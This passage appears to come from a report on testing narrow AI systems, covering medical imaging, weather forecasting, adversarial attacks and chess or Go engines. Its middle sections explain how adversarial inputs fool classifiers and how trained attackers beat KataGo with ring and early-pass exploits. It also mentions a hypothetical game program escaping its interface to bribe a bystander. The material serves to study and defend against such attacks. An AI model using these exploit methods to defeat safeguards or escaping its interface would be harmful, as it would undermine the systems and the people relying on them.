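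The network could learn this rule because X-rays contain signs of where staff took them, such as the metal tokens that mark a patient's left or right side. Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. When they scored the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained at only one hospital had scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, so the combined training had added almost nothing to the network's ability to find pneumonia within either hospital.

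Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai's patients and 0.1% of NIH's had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused both changes, though the Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 patients there had pneumonia.

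Training a separate model for each hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A network could always tell whether an image came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed these differences only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a model could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis.

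### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Google built a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Before clinics used it, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) evaluated it on 25,326 photographs from Thai patients, all of them "gradable", or clear enough to judge.

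Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system had over 90% accuracy in the laboratory but rejected more than a fifth of the clinics' images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections also delayed results, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

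The designers had set the system to reject poor images to protect its accuracy. A cheque reader also rejects poor images, but those go to a clerk in the same bank. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work.

A deep-learning system that screened for diabetic eye disease did well on the patients it could assess. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics from December 2018 to March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening eye disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of the other patients. Specialists who reviewed the same images caught 84.8% and cleared 95.5%. The study excluded people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph. Staff referred 31.5% of patients to a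 specialist, some because the system couldn't grade their images.

Image quality depends on who takes the photograph. In an American study covered by The Hospitalist, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics, which had a trained photographer.

Google's breast cancer system also kept its accuracy in clinics, according to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*. It caught a larger share of cancers than the first human reader, with slightly lower but statistically equivalent specificity. The follow-up lasted only three months, so it probably missed many tumours that neither the system nor the readers had spotted.

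### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Traditional weather models calculate the atmosphere's next state from the equations of physics. AI models learn this step from records of past weather, then repeat it to forecast further ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* that AI models have beaten the best physics-based models at forecasting global weather up to ten days ahead, and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

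A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Nobody can test a model on storms that haven't happened, so Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model from Nvidia. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre. From the standard training data for 1979 to 2015, they therefore removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly meant every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so for comparison they trained another version with a random quarter missing but all the strong storms kept. They trained five copies of each version from different random starting points, then had them forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

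For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from models whose training data included strong storms reached pressures below 970 hPa, the level Sun and colleagues used for Category 5, though about a day late. The models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their predicted pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. The results were similar across the 20 storms. The models trained without strong storms predicted weakening even when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data.

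Running many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions didn't give a warning either. None reached pressures as low as the real storms did, and the few that fell to 970 hPa did so because the simulation was breaking down. Forecasters would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm.

All the versions scored about as well as one another on ordinary weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. Cyclones cover about 0.5% of the points in a global climate simulation, according to *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). If a model's errors tripled at those points and stayed the same elsewhere, its average error would rise by only 1%.

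Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from just one ocean, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The resulting models still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, though usually not as well as a model trained on everything, because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. The data without any strong tropical storms still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these didn't help because a different physical process drives them. An operational design domain (ODD) that set limits on pressure alone would therefore have included Category 5 cyclones even for the model trained without strong tropical storms.

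Sun and colleagues tested only one model on one kind of extreme. They expect other AI models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way. Models trained on the full record, which includes Category 5 storms, forecast such storms fairly well, with some tendency to underestimate their strength. The result is therefore a warning about storms stronger than any in the record.

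*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, another AI model, predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare ones that turned suddenly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* cites evaluations that found substantial shortcomings in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather and severe cyclones.

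Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers behind the FourCastNet experiment, and his colleagues propose combining AI and physics-based models, according to Smart Cities Dive's *Can AI accurately predict weather?* (2026). A fast AI model could flag simulations that seem to be heading towards a rare storm, a physics-based model could calculate those in full, and the results could be used to train the AI model.

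Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, produce unseen storms by making small changes to the starting conditions of real ones. They altered Hurricane Fiona of 2022 until a weather model sent it along a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the American East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Forecasters could use such storms as tests, but another model would supply the reference forecast, so the tests would be only as good as that model.

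### Which problems could earlier tests have found?

Zech and colleagues could detect most of the drop in the pneumonia network's score before any hospital used it, just by scoring each hospital separately and keeping a third hospital out of training. Similarly, Epic could have compared its sepsis labels with a clinical definition and tested the model without the scores made after treatment began. Epic's development data were more than ten times the size of Michigan's sample, but the extra data couldn't correct wrong labels.

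Google could have counted the unusable photographs by including them in a test on photographs from ordinary clinics. Slow connections are also easy to measure in advance, if someone visits the clinic or knows to ask. Predicting from stored images how many patients will miss a second appointment is much harder.

Some effects appear only once people start using the system. Doctors who see a sepsis alarm may order more cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of what defines sepsis in the records, so an alarm can raise the chance that it is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and the new alarm replaced an old one. They note that the problem has no standard solution. Their data also cover only two months at Emory and about 17 at Oregon, so they provide little evidence of how doctors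 respond after years of mostly false alarms. The study didn't measure whether fewer patients died.

The improved sepsis model succeeded partly because it became narrower, with a version adjusted to each health system's patients. As a result, testing one version no longer shows how well the others perform. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, and Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital system check it locally.

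The best advance test for a weather model is probably to leave the strongest known storms out of its training data and check whether it can still forecast them. FourCastNet failed this test. A model that passes has shown that it can extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5, but it might still fail on a storm stronger than any on record.

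## Does a narrow task protect a system against deliberate attack?

An *adversarial input* is an input that someone chooses in order to make a system fail. A forger, for example, will design a cheque so that the bank's software misreads it. A storm may be stronger than any in a weather model's training data, but nobody makes it so on purpose.

A test on ordinary post says little about such inputs, because it estimates an average over the cheques that customers send. Suppose that the cheque reader misreads one of those in 100,000, always because of the same rare pen stroke. The bank could test a million cheques, find about ten errors, and be right about the failure rate. A forger who discovers the stroke puts it on every cheque, and the reader gets all of his cheques wrong. If $A$ is the set of inputs that he can produce, what matters to him is

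$$\max_{x \in A}\ \mathbf{1}[f(x) \text{ violates } S],$$

which is 1 if $A$ contains a single failure and 0 otherwise. The rarity of the failure in ordinary post helps the bank only by making the failure harder to find.

Updating the software doesn't make the old kind of test valid again. A bank's customers switch from business to personal cheques for reasons unrelated to the software, but a forger adapts his cheques to it. If the bank updates the software to handle one misleading stroke, he looks for another.

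### How tiny changes add up to a wrong answer

Suppose that a very simple reader has to decide whether a digit is a 1 or a 7. It looks at a grey image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and computes a score

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The reader returns 1 for a positive score and 7 for a negative score. Half of the weights $w_i$ are $+0.01$ and half are $-0.01$. One image scores 0.8, so the reader correctly returns 1.

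An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by 0.01. A person would hardly notice a 1% change in brightness. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, to $-0.2$, so the reader returns 7.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, so flipping the answer would take an 80-standard-deviation event. A tester could try a million noisy copies of this image and see the right answer every time.

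The effect of coordinated changes generally grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$, and that of random changes in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. With equal weights, the coordinated effect is 100 times the random one for 10,000 pixels, but only about twice as large for the five inputs of the aircraft-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues checked. The small number of inputs helps the defender here, so a system with one task and 10,000 pixels is still exposed.

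Real networks aren't linear, but a ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off, so the same arithmetic often works for small changes.

### Image classifiers and certified robustness

Szegedy and colleagues described altered images of this kind in 2014, and researchers have since found them for many kinds of models. The main defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers alter images to fool the network during training and teach it to classify them correctly. They measure the result by *robust accuracy*, the share of images the network still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed limit.

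Classifiers are close to 100% accurate on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked pictures) of 74% for its best classifier, three percentage points above the previous record. It also fits a trend to the effects of network size and training data, which predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. People also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures. The attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted, so the highest meaningful score is about 90%.

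Those figures apply only to changes of the kind the limit describes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifting the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 images, but not the brightness, cut classifiers' accuracy to below 10%, no better than guessing.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attacks that researchers have thought of. *Certified robustness* is a proof that no change within the limit alters the answer, whatever the attack. For the simple reader above, the proof takes one line. Changing every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ moves the score by at most

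$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 100\,\varepsilon,$$

so an image that scores 0.8 is safe against every change smaller than 0.008 per pixel. The attack worked because it used 0.01. For real networks, the solvers that prove other properties can do the same job, but slowly, and even networks built for easy proofs classify many more pictures correctly than the solvers can certify.

*Randomised smoothing* scales better. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and returns the most common answer. If a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies gives that answer, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then no change smaller than

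$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.58, which allows a change of about 0.006 in each of 10,000 pixels. The system has to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 300 noisy copies all give the same answer, the rule of three puts $p$ above 99% with 95% confidence. Sampling works here even though there is an attacker, because the system draws the noise itself. The price is that it has to read the cheque through the noise.

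A certificate of either kind covers small changes to one image. A forger can instead write a new cheque in any hand, with any pen, rather than alter each pixel of a genuine one by less than 1%. Describing the set $A$ of things the forger might do is the hard part for the defender, and nobody has a complete description for images.

### An attack on the strongest open Go program

The rules of the board game Go fix every legal input, so it has no such gap. Two players take turns placing a stone on a 19-by-19 grid or passing, so an attacker never has more than 362 choices per turn. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

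Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, give further reasons to expect a Go program to withstand attack. The best programs are far stronger than any human. Go is also a contest between opponents, so learning to resist an attack shouldn't make a program worse at Go, whereas it can make an image classifier worse at its task.

KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. The number of steps in that search is called the number of *visits*. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

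Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. Their attacker started as a network with random parameters and played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo and learn little, so they started with early, weak versions and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

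Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer play. They then barred KataGo from passing until passing couldn't change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

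Researchers trained a new attacker against the patched version of KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

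The attacker loses to amateur Go players. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. An attack on a bank's cheque reader can likewise cause an error while leaving the confidence score high, so a bank that uses the score to send doubtful cheques to a clerk may not catch the error.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server under standard conditions. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would win virtually every game against any opponent. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that the world's strongest professional received two stones and extra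 time in a match meant to give him and KataGo roughly equal chances.

People have since used ring attacks to beat several other top programs. In *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant objected that these people were carrying out a strategy that had taken a program great resources to find. That is a fair point about who deserves credit for the wins, but it doesn't help a defender, because the search only has to be done once and anyone can then reuse the result.

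### Why self-play never exposed the flaw

KataGo had played itself for years, and many professionals had used it for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before them. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated in the LessWrong discussion that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. At that rate, a test of 1,000 ordinary games would include about one such ring at most, whereas the attacker produced one in nearly every game.

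Wu also suggested that KataGo had instead learned to count the empty points next to a group of stones, which show whether the group is in danger, by passing a running total from stone to stone. Its network was *convolutional*, which means that each point on the board exchanges information mainly with its neighbours, layer by layer. This method can give the right total for stones in a line or a branching shape. In a ring, the count can go round and include the same points twice, so the group looks safer than it is. As evidence, Wu reported that the misjudgement disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the other features that mattered. He was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. Training does little to replace a method that works in 99.9% of games.

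Self-play is also a problem because both players are the same program and share the blind spot. Neither tries to build a ring, because neither evaluates that as a winning plan.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers had it play a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings already on the board. By May 2023 the original attacker had won none of 50 games against the new version, even though KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacker further against the improved networks, and it won again.

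Tseng and colleagues tested this defence on later versions, and also tested two others. The first was *iterated adversarial training*, with nine rounds in which the defender learned to beat the current attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the new defender. The second replaced the convolutional network with a *transformer*, the design behind chatbots, which can directly combine information from any two points on the board. They trained a new attacker against each finished defender.

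| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| The same | The same | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Trained further again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
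| The same | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | The same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Original, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then adapted the attacker to it, using 8% as much computing as the defence had, and the attacker won 92% of games. It won less often when KataGo looked further ahead, with a win rate of 65% at 4,096 visits and, according to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, 27% at 65,536.

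They also found a way to beat the same version without a ring. KataGo would give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developers added these games to its training too, but the May 2024 version still lost most of its games to an attacker that built a larger, more oblong ring.

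After the nine rounds, the defender could beat every earlier attacker. The new attacker in the table had never played against the defenders from the intermediate rounds. It was trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, and it won 81% of games. It also used a ring. To a person, these rings differ only in details, such as the shape of the small group inside, and are about equally easy to defend against. The defender had learned to handle the rings it had met, but not the general idea that lets a human novice avoid all of them.

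The transformer's defeat is evidence against part of Wu's explanation, since a network that isn't limited to passing counts between neighbours has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, though they can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

Later networks have done better against the original ring attacker. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a convolutional network with one that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games against that attacker, from openings that already contained a ring, the mixed network lost 24% of its games and the convolutional network lost 70%. However, the attacker had learned to beat KataGo rather than these networks, and the paper leaves other attacks to future work. KataGo's December 2023 version lost no games to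 the original attacker, but then lost most of its games to an adapted one.

KataGo now has transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give stronger analysis and misread complicated fights less often. These are improvements in ordinary play, and KataGo was already superhuman at ordinary play when the ring attack beat it.

The Go results show that a narrow task, fixed rules and great skill are not enough to protect a system. Wang and colleagues accept, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Developers of poker and Stratego programs have used training methods meant to avoid exploitable habits, and these methods might work better in Go than self-play.

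### What narrowness is still worth

Whether a system has an attacker depends on who profits from its mistakes, which has little to do with how narrow its task is. Spam filters are narrow, and spammers rewrite their messages every day to get past them. Many other systems have no attacker. A storm doesn't adapt to the forecasting model, and nobody gains when a network overlooks a tumour. The tests described in earlier sections are suitable for these systems, because nobody is choosing inputs to make them fail.

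**Access.** The Go attackers could practise for free, without limit. If a forger can reach the bank's software only by posting cheques, each attempt costs him money, takes days to produce a result and leaves evidence. If one cheque in 100,000 causes an error and he is guessing blindly, 100 forged cheques give him a 0.1% chance of finding one. Limiting access is a good defence against this forger, but a much weaker one if he can buy the same commercial cheque reader and practise at home. An attack can also work on a system it wasn't trained against. The ring attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any training against them. People have also beaten FineArt, whose software isn't public.

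**Extra computing.** In the table, more search usually helped the defender, and it reduced the new attacker's win rate after the nine rounds from 81% to 4%. The 2022 version still lost most of its games, even at ten million visits. Only systems that can look ahead can use this defence. A cheque reader has no future moves to examine, but it can read the amount in both words and figures and reject the cheque if they differ. A forger would then have to cause the same error in two separate readings.

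A narrow interface did not protect KataGo, because a few hundred legal moves per turn lead to about $10^{172}$ possible positions over a whole game. An operational design domain for a Go program would include positions containing a ring of stones, since they are as legal as any others. A narrow interface does remove the attacker's options when the system has so few inputs that a solver can check all of them.

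Limits on the output help more often, because they reduce the damage even when the attack succeeds. If the bank's software sends every amount above 5,000 dollars to a clerk, no forged cheque can make it overpay by more than that.

Such a cap also makes it easier to judge whether the maker can rely on updates, as Drexler proposes. His argument that each machine is unlikely to be the first to meet a new error doesn't hold against an attacker, who can use one flaw on every machine with the same software before the maker responds. But Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack took little computing. Over their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. If the bank could spot the fraud and correct the software after 200 cheques, the forger would gain at most 200 × $5,000, or $1 million. The bank can compare that figure with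 what it would cost him to find the flaw, and lower the cap if the fraud would be profitable.

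## Can people predict a system that outplays them in its own domain?

Nobody at a bank can predict how its cheque reader will read a smudged 7, but a clerk can check the cheque afterwards and tell whether the reading was right. Some narrow systems, though, are so much better than people at their task that even an expert often can't judge a single output. Chess and Go programs are the clearest examples, and most of the evidence comes from them.

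### Foreseeing the moves and foreseeing the result

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described how hard it is to write about minds greater than one's own. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, claims more generally that when a task is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its every move. They could still predict that it would play to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. This inability to predict a more skilled system's particular actions, even when its success is predictable,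 is called *Vingean unpredictability*.

Predicting a program's moves is separate from predicting whether it will win. Suppose a good player writes down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second program picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Her forecast for any one turn is the same for both programs, but she still expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has probably found something she missed, whereas the same move from the random program is probably a blunder.

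The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on the result. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) guesses that the chess program Stockfish 17 would have a rating of about 3000 if it looked only 20 half-moves ahead (a half-move, or *ply*, is one player's turn). Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, had 2839 at the time. On those figures, the restricted Stockfish would score about 0.72 against him.

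Single moves are much harder to predict. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared 15 weakened versions of Stockfish with human players and found that they chose the same move as the human 33% to 41% of the time. A player who expects Stockfish to move as he would is therefore wrong more often than right. Even with a 41% chance of guessing each move, he would predict every move of a 40-move game only about once in three quadrillion attempts, assuming the guesses were independent.

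The best-known case of a Go program surprising people came in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. Its 37th move in the second game baffled commentators. AlphaGo's team put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, according to *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026). A stronger player can also fail to predict a weaker one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's 78th move in the fourth game. AlphaGo then made an error and lost that game, its only loss in a match it won 4–1.

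### A rating holds only against familiar opponents

The Elo formula assumes that one number describes a player's strength against every opponent. The ring attacker that Wang and colleagues trained won 97.3% of its games against the Go program KataGo, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. But amateurs beat the attacker and KataGo beats amateurs, so no set of ratings can fit all three results.

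KataGo was still playing to win in the games it lost, so predictions of its aim were correct. The prediction that it would succeed was based on games against people and ordinary programs, and it failed against an opponent unlike any of them. A rating, like other test scores, depends on the same-distribution assumption, applied here to opponents instead of inputs. A developer can therefore say only that the program will beat opponents like those it has already played.

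### Yampolskiy's proof and what it leaves open

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tries to prove that the actions of a sufficiently intelligent system must be unpredictable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, means by this that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions the system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof concerns a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person, and works by contradiction:

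1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He gives the same proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

The weak point is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be as smart as it is. A person with a copy of Deep Blue can find its next move by running the copy, without becoming a better chess player. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry adds that a person could even work through the program's calculations on paper. The entry allows for this by saying that people can't predict the moves "without machine aid". But calculating by hand would be slow. Press and Golubev note that the latest Stockfish evaluates millions of positions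 a second. Someone who evaluated one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than eleven days to reproduce each second of its search.

The proof assumes a person working unaided, but testers can run the system. If the system is fixed and repeatable, running it on an input shows them exactly what it does with that input. Their difficulty is predicting what it will do with inputs they don't have yet.

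*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) states such assumptions in a related theorem from game theory. The theorem implies that an AI can't outperform a person in every game if the person is rational and has access to the AI's strategy, and the AI can't predict the person's choices. Without access, the person has to rely on a belief about the strategy that may be wrong, so the AI may be superhuman. The ring attacker had something close to access because it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and it won despite being a far weaker player in general.

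Even for an unaided person, the proof rules out only predicting *every* decision. A person could still foresee 99 in 100. Many of a chess program's moves are easy to guess, and when the rules allow only one move, anyone can foresee it with certainty. Predicting most moves doesn't make people as good as the program, since missing one in 100 may be enough to lose the game. But a system that is "unpredictable" in Yampolskiy's sense may surprise people often or rarely. He accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people may forecast an overall outcome.

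He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". That doesn't follow, because people can sometimes rule out a system's harmful decisions without knowing which of the remaining decisions it will make. The bank does this when it sends every amount above 5,000 dollars to a clerk.

Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the system and the person predicting it. The ring attacker is a counterexample, since it plays worse than amateurs but still does things that Go players didn't expect. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains in his Arbital entry *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that a system that is less competent overall may still surprise people by searching a part of the possibilities that they find hard to handle.

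### Small domains and closed interfaces

The principle has exceptions, and narrow systems are more likely than others to fall under them. One exception is a domain small enough for perfect play. No tic-tac-toe player, however intelligent, can beat a person who knows the basic strategy. In any solved game, a person can likewise look up the best moves, though several may be equally good.

The other exception is a limit on what the system can do at all. In Yudkowsky's example, a novice facing a strong chess program can't imagine everything it might do on the board, but can predict without any skill at chess that it won't knock the board over, because it has no arm.

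Yudkowsky adds the caveat that every computer is part of the real world. He imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander 20,000 dollars to punch its opponent. Nothing suggests that a chess or tic-tac-toe program could do this, but the caveat shows that the claim "it can only make legal moves" depends on the machine and its connections as well as its software, so engineers have to check both. Yampolskiy's survey of predictable properties includes a limit that holds regardless of the interface, which is that even an arbitrarily clever agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

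### Scoring without understanding

Testers can measure a system's success without understanding its moves if they have an independent way to tell success from failure. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise checkmate, and a simple program can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found. A weak player could therefore test a chess program over 1,000 independent games. If the program won 910 and lost the other 90, the 95% interval for its expected score would run from about 0.89 to 0.93, which is a lead of roughly 370 to 440 Elo points over those opponents.

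Being more accurate than people doesn't by itself make a system hard to grade. Suppose the cheque reader misreads one cheque in 100,000 and a clerk misreads one in 10,000. On a million cheques, they would disagree on about 110, and the clerk would be wrong on about 100 of those. The bank can still grade the reader, because a colleague who rechecks those cheques can usually see who was right.

A chess program may rate a position as winning for White when a grandmaster thinks it is level, and studying the position for longer won't necessarily show the grandmaster which assessment is right. The result of the game doesn't settle the question either, because a program can win despite a bad move. Software engineers call this the *oracle problem*, in which a tester has an output but nothing to compare it with. It also affects forecasts of distant events, whose answers arrive too late to be useful.

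### Contradictions in superhuman chess engines

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose to look for contradictions instead of errors. Suppose that a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. Nobody needs to know anything about football to see that at least one figure is wrong. In general, the tester finds a relation $P$ between inputs that guarantees a relation $Q$ between their right answers, and checks whether

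$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

holds for the system $f$. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*.

They applied it to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program (or *engine*) that learned by playing itself. Leela scores a position from −1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win). Four changes to a position should leave its score the same or almost the same. The table shows the share of positions in which the score changed by more than a given amount.

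| Change to the position | Positions tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

Large contradictions in Leela's evaluations were rare, but a novice could recognise them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because the move let White force checkmate.

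Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. At 1,600 search steps, 0.05% of random pawnless positions produced a contradiction larger than 0.5. A method that looked for failures by repeatedly modifying the worst positions raised this to between 0.2% and 0.5% over three runs. Fluri and colleagues also found contradictions of all four kinds in Stockfish, which works differently.

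A contradiction proves that at least one of the system's answers is wrong, but not which one. Finding no contradictions proves much less, since an engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all four checks.

Fixing one kind of contradiction doesn't fix the others. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4, a 2023 language model, for the probabilities of future events. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities that something would and wouldn't happen added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Instructing the model to consider both questions together cut this to 2.9%, but large disagreements between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A tester who trains a system to pass the known checks can't assume that it has become consistent in general.

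AI systems seem to behave more consistently when their input is small. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, made bail decisions from a few facts about each suspect. When a suspect's record was made worse, it changed a refusal to an approval in only 5% of cases. Fluri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of features, which allows the model to use simple rules. They add that its decisions may still be legally wrong.

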